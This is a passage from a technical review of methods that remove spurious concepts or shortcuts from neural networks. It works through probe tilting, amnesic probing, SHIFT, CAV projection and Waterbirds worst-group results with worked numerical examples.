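Suppose that *m* now measures evidence for nursing as opposed to a professorship and *p* measures evidence that the person is a woman, and that the four groups lie at these points (*m*, *p*):

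- female nurses: (1, 1.73)
- male professors: (−1, −1.73)
- female professors: (−1, 3)
- male nurses: (1, −3)

A probe that uses only *p* classifies everyone correctly with a margin of 1.73. Tilting its direction 30 degrees towards *m*, so that it uses 0.5*m* + 0.87*p*, moves female nurses and male professors out to a distance of 2 from the boundary. The other two groups, which started further away, end up at 2.1. The accuracy is still 100%, but the margin has grown from 1.73 to 2, so training selects the tilted probe over the original. Kumar and colleagues' general proof also starts from a probe that uses only gender features, and shows that some small weight on the occupation features always increases the margin.

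Null-space projection then removes the tilted direction. Take an occupation classifier that reads only *m* and calls anyone with a positive score a nurse. It doesn't use gender at all. Projecting out (0.5, 0.87) turns its reading into

m − 0.5 (0.5m + 0.87p) = 0.75m − 0.43p

A woman at (1, 2) had a score of 1, and the classifier correctly labeled her a nurse. After the correction, her score is 0.75 − 0.87 = −0.12, so the classifier labels her a professor. A man with the same evidence for nursing, at (1, −2), now scores 1.62. The correction has made the classifier depend on gender, which it previously ignored.

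After the first projection, all the activations lie on a single line, with more of the women towards one end and more of the men towards the other. A second round would therefore train another probe and project out that line, leaving the occupation classifier no information to use.

Kumar and colleagues prove that both kinds of damage happen in general. If the first probe uses both gender and occupation features, its projection mixes them in a way that later rounds can't undo. If it uses only occupation features, the projection damages those and leaves the gender features untouched. Every further round that finds a new direction shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

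The proof assumes that the network producing the activations stays fixed and that occupation and gender have separate coordinates, but real activations don't separate them this way. The proof also applies less strongly to the refined method that Ravfogel and colleagues used on the biographies. That method trains each gender probe within a single occupation, where the occupation label can't predict gender, so the probe is less likely to tilt. Kumar and colleagues train their own "clean" probes in the same way. Some tilt may remain if, for example, male and female nurses tend to work in different specialties.

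### What happened to classifiers that had nothing to correct

To test the theory, Kumar and colleagues applied null-space projection to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, so a good method should have changed nothing. They trained these classifiers only on examples with one value of the concept. One task was to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept. Two others used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. In a fourth, artificial task, the classifier had to spot number words, and the concept was sentence length.

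The experiments varied how often the concept and the correct answer went together, from 50% of examples (no association) upwards. On the contradiction task, projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the association was above 50%. On the two tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Accuracy on the artificial task also fell to chance, and it fell faster when the association was stronger.

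Stopping the projection as soon as accuracy begins to drop can leave a classifier that relies more on the shortcut than the original did. In the artificial task, the researchers could measure this reliance directly by changing the length of a sentence and seeing how far the classifier's probability moved. With an 80% association, accuracy dropped after about seven rounds. At that point, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the projection.

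Ravfogel and colleagues' results on tweets fit this pattern. They varied how strongly the author's race was associated with the tweet's sentiment. When there was no association, projection barely changed accuracy (0.76 to 0.75). When 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class came from the associated group, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of this loss is desirable because the original classifier gained accuracy by using race, but a classifier that ignored race should have scored around 0.76.

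Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network against a probe for the concept, as Learning Not to Learn did with the skin images. On the contradiction task, this somewhat lowered the network's reliance on the concept, but it made no significant difference on the other three tasks. When they applied it to a clean contradiction classifier, the classifier began to use negation words. The probe's accuracy levelled off at about the strength of the association, as it would have if the network had kept only legitimate features, so the probe couldn't show whether the removal had worked.

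They recommend two checks. One is to run any removal method on a clean classifier and confirm that it does no harm. The other is a spuriousness score, which uses the examples where the usual association fails, such as male nurses and female professors:

ψ = |1 − accuracy of the classifier on these examples / accuracy of a clean classifier on them|

If the classifier recognises 60% of these people and a clean one recognises 90%, ψ is 0.33. A value of 0 means the two do equally well. On the artificial task, the score correlated at 0.83 with the direct measurement.

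The score needs no access to the activations, and it measures what matters to the people whom the classifier might misjudge. But it doesn't separate reliance on gender from other damage to the classifier. A classifier that guesses at random gets half of these people right, which gives ψ = 0.44 against the same clean classifier, even though it doesn't use gender at all. Comparing accuracy on typical and untypical examples helps, because random guessing lowers both and a gender shortcut lowers only the second.

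### Erasing a concept to see whether the model needs it

Erasure can also test whether a network uses a concept. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the concept from the network's activations, run the remaining layers, and measure the change in performance. If performance drops, they infer that the network was using the concept.

Almost any interference lowers performance, so the test needs a control that erases a random subspace of the same size. Belrose and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments on BERT, using parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) as the concept. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict parts of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Null-space projection had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE had only mild effects up to layer 8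 and its largest at layer 11. The layers where BERT seems to use parts of speech therefore depend on the erasure method.

Belrose and colleagues then erased parts of speech at every layer of larger language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error was 0.69 bits per byte of text both without erasure and with random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method. A predictor that knows only how common each word is would have an error of 2.90, so SAL had removed far more than grammar. LEACE also pushed the error of three of the four Pythia models, another family, above that of such a predictor for their training text. Belrose and colleagues see this as strong evidence that language models rely on parts of speech. The random-erasure control does rule out that removing any few dimensions would have caused the damage, but it doesn't show how much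 came from losing parts of speech and how much from losing other things that go with them.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, erasing a concept ruined clean classifiers that didn't use it, so amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that they did. A random control wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because random directions seldom overlap with the occupation features. A gender probe's direction does overlap with them, since gender and occupation are associated.

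*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) makes the random control part of its definition of use. The study examined three networks trained on EEG recordings (electrical activity measured at the scalp), five clinical tasks such as sleep staging and seizure detection, and 63 features that specialists already compute by hand. A feature counts as used in a given network and task only if it meets four conditions:

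1. A probe can read it from the activations.
2. Erasing it lowers performance on held-out data, and the lower end of the uncertainty range is above zero.
3. The drop is still statistically significant after allowing for the number of features tested.
4. The drop is larger than the drop from erasing a random subspace.

Of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature, 847 passed the reading test and 648 met all four conditions. In the other 199, nearly a quarter of the readable cases, the network contained the feature but the tests did not show that the network relied on it. The 648 may be an overcount, because EEG features are related and erasing one can remove part of another. The 199 may also be an overcount, because the study erases each feature at a single layer and a network may have other ways to get the information.

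For example, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, asked whether the network AION-1 uses a galaxy's spatial extent (how spread out its light is). They used AION-1 to estimate galaxies' redshifts, a proxy for distance, from brightness measurements and images. After the first of the network's 12 blocks, a linear probe could predict spatial extent with an R² of 0.903, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. LEACE reduced this to 0, but after the attention step of the second block, the R² was back at 0.909, almost the same as in the untouched network (0.912).

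The eraser had removed the extent from the average over all the parts of the image, so the information probably survived in the pattern across the parts, and the next layer put it back together. The erasure still lowered the score of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 when the researchers fitted the eraser to shuffled labels. Replacing the galaxy images with pictures of a compact blob of the same total brightness lowered the R² of the network's own redshift estimates from 0.931 to 0.556. The two drops aren't directly comparable, since giving the network a false image does more harm than removing a clue. But a tester who relied on the erasure alone would have concluded that the extent mattered only a little.

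Zhang and colleagues also found both kinds of misleading probe result among the first block's 12 attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input. Switching off the head from which a probe could best read the extent changed the R² of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002, because the other 11 heads carried the same information. Another head mattered most for dusty galaxies, where switching it off lowered the R² by 0.108. Yet a linear probe could barely read the amount of dust from that head's output (R² of 0.264), and the researchers couldn't work out what the head computes.

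Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, tested erasure against known effects. They had GPT-4o write medical forum posts from lists of symptoms, then change one symptom and write the post again with everything else fixed. The change in a classifier's answer between the two versions is the symptom's true effect on the classifier. They also estimated these effects by using LEACE to erase the symptom from the activations, and checked how often the estimates ranked two symptoms in the right order. LEACE scored 0.46, about what guessing would give. The best method, which looked for a similar existing post in which the symptom differed, scored 0.75. Asking a language model to edit the post scored only 0.36 on this data set, so rewriting the text is not always better than erasing the symptom from the activations.

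Probe results support only narrow conclusions. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer in a form this kind of probe can read, so a later layer could use it. A probe that fails after an erasure shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, can't read the concept at that layer. A nonlinear probe might still read it, the concept might be readable among nurses alone, or a later layer might reconstruct it. More powerful probes reduce this doubt but don't remove it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without doing damage, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

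### Biographies in which gender and occupation are unlinked

A better test checks how the occupation classifier performs when gender no longer predicts the answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on a correction called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming). They built a training set of only male professors and female nurses from the same collection of biographies. Gender predicts occupation perfectly in this set, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which of the two a classifier should learn. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

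The classifier is a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find out what information it uses, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to something a person can name. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and selected the 67 most important. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the occupation, including one that promotes words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original training set.

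The researchers scored each classifier's answers twice, against the person's occupation and against the person's gender (counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman"). A classifier that ignores gender should match it 50% of the time. Because the four groups are equally large, these two figures also determine the accuracy on the untypical groups, female professors and male nurses together. It equals the occupation accuracy minus the gender match plus 50 points:

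| Classifier | Occupation accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy on untypical groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier correctly identified about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only a quarter of female professors and male nurses. The original classifier's spuriousness score is 0.74 when the classifier trained on balanced data is used as the clean one. SHIFT reduces the score to 0.10, and retraining brings it down to 0.03.

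The retraining result is the most convincing part. Gender still predicted occupation as well as before in the training set, so a classifier that could easily have found gender elsewhere in the activations should have started using it again. Instead, accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0% to 89.0%. On the 28-occupation task, however, refitting after LEACE widened the gap. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the correction, but both show that refitting is a useful stress test.

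Removing neurons had an unfair advantage over SHIFT, because the researchers used the balanced test data to help choose the 55 neurons, but it still worked much worse. Individual neurons seldom represent only one concept, so removing them also removes occupation information along with gender information. A correction that removes a direction shared by several concepts does similar damage to image classifiers.

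SHIFT without retraining left some reliance on gender. Accuracy was about eight points higher on the typical groups than on the untypical ones, and one of the untypical groups was at 76%. SHIFT may be unable to remove some of the remaining gender information, because the autoencoders miss between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and people can't inspect or remove that part. The method also depends on someone recognising what each feature represents, which was feasible with 67 features and two occupations in a very small model.

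## Reflections on skin images and objects behind synthetic birds: what a correction destroys

SHIFT could keep the occupation features because people inspected each feature before deleting it. Projection has no such check and edits every input along the artifact's direction, whatever else that direction encodes. Bareeva and colleagues measured the effect on images that never contained the artifact. Any legitimate performance lost along with the artifact is the correction's collateral loss.

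Two of the three settings use FunnyBirds, a program that renders birds from interchangeable parts (beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings) and places them among background objects.

- **Green box.** There are two classes of bird, A and B, with 5,000 images each. A third of the A birds have a green box beside them and carry the wrong label, B, so the network learns that a box means B. An attacker could plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in the same way. The test images have the correct labels.
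- **Ten objects.** There are ten classes, A to J, with 1,000 images each. Half the A birds appear with between one and ten particular objects that no other class has. Every scene has at least ten background objects in total, so counting them doesn't help. Classes A to D differ only in their beaks, which makes the objects a tempting shortcut.
- **Skin.** The ISIC2019 photographs contain natural bandages, ink marks and reflections of light. These go with ordinary moles or with benign keratoses, another harmless growth. The researchers tested on the ordinary images and on a copy with a reflection pasted onto every one.

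They projected out pattern CAVs after the last convolutional layer, without retraining. To remove several artifacts at once, they used

h(a) = a − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ (a − z)

where the columns of V are the CAVs. The result is the point nearest to *a* that has the same coordinate as *z* along every CAV. The middle factor stops the formula from subtracting the same thing twice when CAVs overlap. With CAVs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an image at (1, 0) relative to *z* would lose (1.64, 0.48) if each projection were subtracted separately. The formula removes exactly (1, 0).

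### The damage

These are the results in percent before and after plain projection. "Artifact accuracy" is accuracy on test images that contain the artifact, which in the skin setting means natural artifacts.

| Setting | Network | Clean accuracy | Clean F1 | Artifact accuracy | Attribution on artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | ResNet18 | 98.8 → 40.1 | 98.7 → 28.6 | 12.1 → 100.0 | 28.6 → 17.9 |
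| Green box | VGG16 | 98.8 → 59.9 | 98.7 → 37.5 | 27.3 → 0.0 | 22.7 → 11.8 |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 → 91.6 | 99.4 → 90.9 | 6.1 → 3.0 | 37.0 → 24.8 |
| Ten objects | ResNet18 | 93.3 → 3.6 | 92.4 → 0.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 5.2 → 3.8 |
| Ten objects | VGG16 | 91.8 → 4.6 | 91.4 → 2.4 | 97.0 → 100.0 | 5.2 → 4.5 |
| Ten objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 → 10.7 | 83.1 → 1.9 | 97.0 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 3.5 |
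| Skin | ResNet18 | 83.3 → 61.0 | 79.4 → 21.5 | 80.4 → 80.4 | 9.1 → 8.2 |
| Skin | VGG16 | 79.5 → 63.8 | 73.2 → 30.9 | 78.6 → 76.8 | 18.3 → 15.1 |
| Skin | EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 → 51.5 | 82.0 → 8.5 | 83.9 → 60.7 | 11.2 → 9.9 |

Attribution on the artifacts fell in all nine cases, but so did clean accuracy. A tester who looked only at attribution would have counted nine successes. With ten objects projected out, ResNet18 classified 3.6% of clean images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

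The correction turned ResNet18 into a network that gives the same answer to every picture. Its accuracy on images with a green box rose from 12.1% to 100%, the best-looking result in the table, but all of those images show A birds. The percentages fit a test set of 33 birds with a box and 167 without, where the 167 are made up of 67 A birds and 100 B birds. A program that always answered "A" would get all 33 box images right and 67 of the 167 clean ones (40.1%), which matches ResNet18's scores exactly.

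VGG16 collapsed to the other class. It scores 59.9% on clean images and 0% on images with a box, exactly what always answering "B" would give. Artifact accuracy is 100% for one network and 0% for the other, although both are equally useless.

The F1 scores confirm this. For a single class, F1 is

2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the images correctly assigned to the class, FP those wrongly assigned to it and FN those it missed. The reported figures match the version that averages this over all classes with equal weight. A network that always answers "A" has an F1 of 57.3 for A and 0 for B, and the average is 28.6.

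The same calculation explains the ten-object results. ResNet18 scored 3.6% with an F1 of 0.7, which is what a network gets by always answering "A" when 3.6% of the clean test birds belong to that class. EfficientNet-B0 always predicted the same one of the other nine classes, so it scored 10.7% on clean images and misclassified every bird with an added object.

After the correction, EfficientNet-B0 could no longer tell the classes of skin image apart. Ordinary moles make up about half of the data set, and a program that answered "mole" every time would get the same accuracy (51.5%) and F1 (8.5). The accuracy alone makes the loss look serious but only partial.

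### What to report

Reports should give both clean and artifact accuracy, because either can look good in a network that has stopped working. Per-class accuracy reveals a collapse, since one class goes to 100% and the rest to zero. When there are too many classes to list, averaged F1 reveals it in a single number. It also helps to report what always giving the same answer would score on each test set. VGG16's accuracy on skin images with a pasted reflection rose from 20.1% to 56.8% after projection, but always answering "mole" scores about 52%, so the rise is weak evidence of recovery.

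F1 can also mislead when the artifact test set contains only one class. One of the conditional corrections described below classified 32 of the 33 box images correctly, an accuracy of 97.0%, but its F1 was 49.2. The one error added a second class with an F1 of zero, which halved the average. The better solution is to put the artifact on images of every class, as Pahde and colleagues did with their rings and timestamps.

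This was even more necessary for the ten-object test set. Its added objects appear only with A birds, and the uncorrected ResNet18 already scored 100% on them. The setting can therefore reveal the damage a correction does, but can't show whether the network has stopped using the objects to recognise A birds.

Delzer and Bender use the average group accuracy, the unweighted mean over the four combinations of class and artifact. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50% on this measure, however unequal the groups are in size.

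### Why clean images move

Projection assumes that images without the artifact don't vary along the artifact's direction. Bareeva and colleagues checked this by plotting where 500 clean images fell along it. In the green-box ResNet18, the clean images varied a lot along this direction, and the B birds lay far towards the "green box" end. In the training data, a box always came with the label B, so the network had apparently learned to represent the box with some of the same features as a B bird.

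The reference point *z* is the mean of the artifact-free examples, which the researchers took from class A alone. Projection therefore gives every image the coordinate of a typical A bird along the CAV.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, an image's coordinate along the box direction and its remaining evidence for B, and answers "B" when the sum exceeds 2. Typical values are:

| Image | Along box direction | Other evidence for B | Sum before | Sum after projection |
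|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bird with box | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B bird | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Before the correction, the network mistakes the A bird with a box for a B bird. Projection sets the first number to 0 for every image, which fixes that mistake but makes the network miss every B bird. This account fits ResNet18, which collapsed to A in both bird settings. It doesn't explain why VGG16 collapsed to B, so the networks must differ in ways that the average position of a class doesn't capture.

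The example also shows that accuracy can collapse while the information survives. The B bird still scores 1 and the A birds 0, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them. Accuracy can't distinguish evidence that the projection erased from evidence that it only moved to the wrong side of the threshold. AUC could, because it depends only on the ranking of the scores. Retraining the layers after the projection could also distinguish them. Delzer and Bender warn that the earlier layers must stay frozen during such retraining, or the network may learn to encode the artifact in a new direction that the projection misses.

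In theory, the ten-object setting shouldn't need retraining. Delzer and Bender explain that when an artifact occurs in only one class, the biased network and an ideal one agree on images without the artifact, so moving every image to the artifact-free side should be harmless. The results show that this argument depends heavily on the artifact's direction being perpendicular to everything else. In EfficientNet-B0, the cosine between one object's CAV and the average direction of one bird class was 0.90, so projecting out that CAV removes most of what distinguishes the class. Damage also accumulates, and VGG16's clean accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the ten objects.

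The clean skin images that most strongly activated the reflection direction showed pale skin or white patches, which Bareeva and colleagues point out may matter for the diagnosis. Removing "reflection" therefore also removes some of the network's information about skin colour. Pahde and colleagues similarly note in their 2025 medical study that the colour patterns of a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. If so, the loss may be greater for some patients than for others, and a single clean accuracy for the whole test set would hide the difference. Neither study reports accuracy by skin tone.

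### Correcting only some images

The remedy that Bareeva and colleagues propose is conditional projection, which Pahde and colleagues later applied to rings and timestamps. The network first runs normally. A rule then decides which artifacts, if any, to remove, and the later layers run again on the edited activations. They tested two rules and their combination:

- **Class rule.** Correct only if the network has predicted a class that goes with the artifact, such as "benign keratosis" for reflections. This also protects classes that need the feature, like the zebras whose stripes resemble hurdles.
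- **Detector rule.** Correct only if a linear classifier at the same layer detects the artifact.

The detector rule worked for ResNet18 in the green-box setting. Accuracy on images with a box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.6% (two more errors in 167 images). The class rule on its own left clean accuracy at 40.1%. The network predicts "B" for every B bird, so every B bird triggered the correction, which made the network misclassify it.

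Several of the other recoveries are less impressive than they look. In VGG16, the class rule restored clean accuracy to its uncorrected value of 98.8%, but accuracy on box images also stayed at its uncorrected value of 27.3%. The correction changed no answers, probably because the rule applies only to images the network has classified as B, and projection in VGG16 pushes images towards B. Attribution on the box still fell by half, from 22.7% to 11.3%, so the correction would again have looked successful by that measure. The same seems to have happened with ResNet18 and VGG16 in the ten-object setting, where the class rule reproduced the uncorrected scores in every column except attribution.

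EfficientNet-B0 shows the opposite failure. With ten objects and the class rule, its clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 83.4%, but its F1 fell from 83.1 to 74.3, and its accuracy on birds with added objects fell from 97.0% to zero. The network now assigned nearly every bird it had recognised as A to another class. This lowered the averaged F1 more than overall accuracy, because A counts for a tenth of the F1 but few clean test birds belong to A.

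### What the condition costs on skin images

The skin results allow a fairer test because the pasted reflections appear on lesions of every class. The last column gives results for the photographs with natural artifacts. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Projection applied | Clean F1 | Pasted reflection: accuracy | Pasted reflection: F1 | Natural artifacts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
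| ResNet18 | Never | 79.4 | 50.1 | 50.2 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18 | Always | 21.5 | 45.1 | 14.4 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18 | Class rule | 79.1 | 59.5 | 52.4 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18 | Detector rule | 79.0 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 82.1 |
| VGG16 | Never | 73.2 | 20.1 | 17.7 | 78.6 |
| VGG16 | Always | 30.9 | 56.8 | 24.3 | 76.8 |
| VGG16 | Class rule | 72.4 | 47.7 | 32.1 | 78.6 |
| VGG16 | Detector rule | 72.4 | 27.6 | 15.4 | 82.1 |
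| EfficientNet-B0 | Never | 82.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 83.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Always | 8.5 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 60.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Class rule | 71.6 | 65.7 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Detector rule | 79.8 | 59.8 | 45.1 | 60.7 |

Both rules prevent most of the damage to clean images, except that EfficientNet-B0 still loses ten points with the class rule. The benefit on images with reflections is smaller and less consistent. The class rule's accuracy results support Bareeva and colleagues' claim that conditional correction consistently beats the uncorrected networks on these images. However, the class rule raised F1 from 17.7 to 32.1 in VGG16 and by two points in ResNet18, but lowered it by four points in EfficientNet-B0. The detector rule lowered F1 in all three networks.

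The detectors account for part of this. In the VGG16 experiment, every image had a pasted reflection. Projecting every image raised accuracy by 37 points and cut attribution on the reflection by 25 points, while projecting only the images the detector flagged raised accuracy by 7.5 points and cut attribution by 8. The detector probably missed most of the pasted reflections, although its accuracy on held-out photographs was 93.4%.

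The detector's 93.4% accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers allowed up to five photographs without the artifact for each one with it. At that ratio, a detector that never reported a reflection would score 83%, and one that scored 93.4% could miss as many as 40% of the reflections. The researchers' detector was also trained on natural reflections, which may look different from pasted ones. A tester should therefore report the detector's miss rate on the same images used to test the correction.

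Even a perfect detector would leave the other problem, because images that do contain the artifact go through the same projection as before and lose the same core features. On photographs with natural artifacts, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 60.7% with the detector rule, and its F1 was 18.9. Projecting every image gave the same scores, so for these patients the conditional correction is as harmful as the plain one. A network that predicted "mole" whenever a picture contained a bandage, an ink mark or a reflection would also get these scores. EfficientNet-B0's F1 of 79.8 on clean images does not reflect this failure. The test set seems to have only 56 photographs with natural artifacts, but the drop amounts to 13 of them, too many to attribute to chance.

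### Separating overlapping directions

Conditional correction limits how many images suffer the damage. Another approach is to make the projection itself less damaging. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, estimate the CAVs of many concepts together and penalise any overlap between them:

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept's CAV, scaled to length one, so CCᵀ is the table of cosines between every pair of CAVs. I is what that table would be if all the CAVs were at right angles to each other. The first term keeps each CAV pointing towards its concept, and α sets how strongly the second term pushes the CAVs apart. With α between about 0.0001 and 1, the CAVs became almost perpendicular and still detected their concepts well. With much larger α, they detected their concepts far worse.

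They tested this with VGG16, which had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities' faces. They stamped a date on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also put a white box on 50% of the images with a date and 10% of those without, so that the ordinary CAV for "date" partly encoded the box. Projecting out that CAV improved accuracy only slightly on images with a date and lowered it sharply on clean ones. The separated CAV did well on both.

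This is encouraging, but the overlap in this experiment came from the example images, where dates and boxes often occurred together. CAVs computed from pairs of images that differ only in the artifact already avoid that problem. Bareeva and colleagues used such pairs, and performance on their clean images still dropped, which suggests that their networks represent reflections and pale skin in similar ways.

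When the overlap lies in the network itself, separating the CAVs preserves more of the valid concept but removes less of the shortcut. In the earlier example, the bandage lies along (1, 0) and the irregular border along (0.6, 0.8). Turning the bandage's CAV until it is perpendicular to the border gives (0.8, −0.6). Projecting that out leaves the evidence for an irregular border untouched, whereas the original projection removed 36% of it, but 60% of the length of the bandage's shift now survives. The method also protects only concepts that someone has labelled. The celebrity photographs come with labels for 40 attributes, including pale skin, but a tester working on skin lesions would first have to realise that pale skin was at risk.

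## Waterbirds: accuracy on the worst group

Clean accuracy and artifact accuracy are both averages, so they can hide a small group of images that a network usually gets wrong. Worst-group accuracy is meant to expose such a group. Much of the research that uses it relies on Waterbirds, a collection of artificial bird pictures in which the background is the artifact.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of a standard collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds a forest. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background:

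| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

In the validation and test images, half the birds of each kind are on land and half on water. The measure is

worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct answers in *g* / images in *g*)

Sagawa and colleagues also report an average accuracy, weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training images. An ordinarily trained ResNet50 averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. Later work on shortcuts adopted the data set and both measures.

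### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO, the method that Bissoto and colleagues later used on skin lesions. It concentrates training on the worst group by keeping a weight for each group, increasing the weight when the group's loss is high, and scaling the updates from that group's images by the weight.

Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data, because it has nothing left to improve once every group's training loss is close to zero. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group. Group DRO raised that to 76.9%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, ordinary training and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group.

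Group DRO worked much better with a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents memorisation. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%. The same penalty lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every image fails on the rare ones first. Small groups also generalise less well from training to test images, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

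After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ordinary training. Anders and colleagues expect a successful correction to cause a small loss in average accuracy like this one.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got similar results using group labels for only the validation images. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then refitted only its last layer by logistic regression on ten random balanced subsets of the validation images and averaged the weights. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

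The table compares this with published results for other methods. Just Train Twice trains a second network with more weight on the images that the first one misclassified. The balanced subset method uses ordinary training on the same number of images from each group. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs like those in UNMASK, with negation words as the shortcut.

| Method | Group labels used for | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
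|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Balanced subset | Training and tuning | 89.1% | – | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Retraining and tuning, on validation images only | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

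Last-layer retraining matches Group DRO on the two image tasks and trails it by three points on MultiNLI.

### Evidence that the network had learned the birds

A new last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, so the 92.9% shows that the biased network could tell the birds apart. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this without retraining anything. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations and tested each on the usual test set and on the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies:

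| Training images | Usual backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the birds on a matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on a matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All on a matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without a background to mislead them, the biased networks did almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Even the network trained without any mismatched birds reached 94.0%.

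These networks had been trained on ImageNet, which includes many bird photographs, so they may already have had good bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with small networks trained from scratch on "dominoes", images with a simple shape on top (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder one below. The top half was the shortcut. When it matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify the bottom half almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

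They also point out that blacking out the top half to remove the shortcut doesn't make it neutral, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so an empty square looks more like a 1. Grey backgrounds might have a similar effect, which makes the retraining result the stronger of the two pieces of evidence.

### What retraining leaves in place

After the retraining, a probe could read the background from the earlier layers as accurately as before. Only the background's weight in the final score changed.

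Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a positive total means "waterbird", and the background adds 3 if it is water and subtracts 3 if it is land. Suppose also that a clearly visible gull adds 5 and a half-hidden one adds 2. On land, their totals are 2 and −1, so the network misclassifies the half-hidden gull. If retraining shrinks the background's contribution to 0.5 in either direction, the totals become 4.5 and 1.5, and the network classifies both gulls correctly.

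Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied small networks trained on artificial data, where they controlled the core feature and the shortcut exactly. Separate groups of neurons learned the two features. Retraining lowered the last-layer weights of the shortcut neurons relative to the others. When the shortcut was strongly correlated with the label in the training data, the shortcut neurons persisted even after the network had learned the core feature well.

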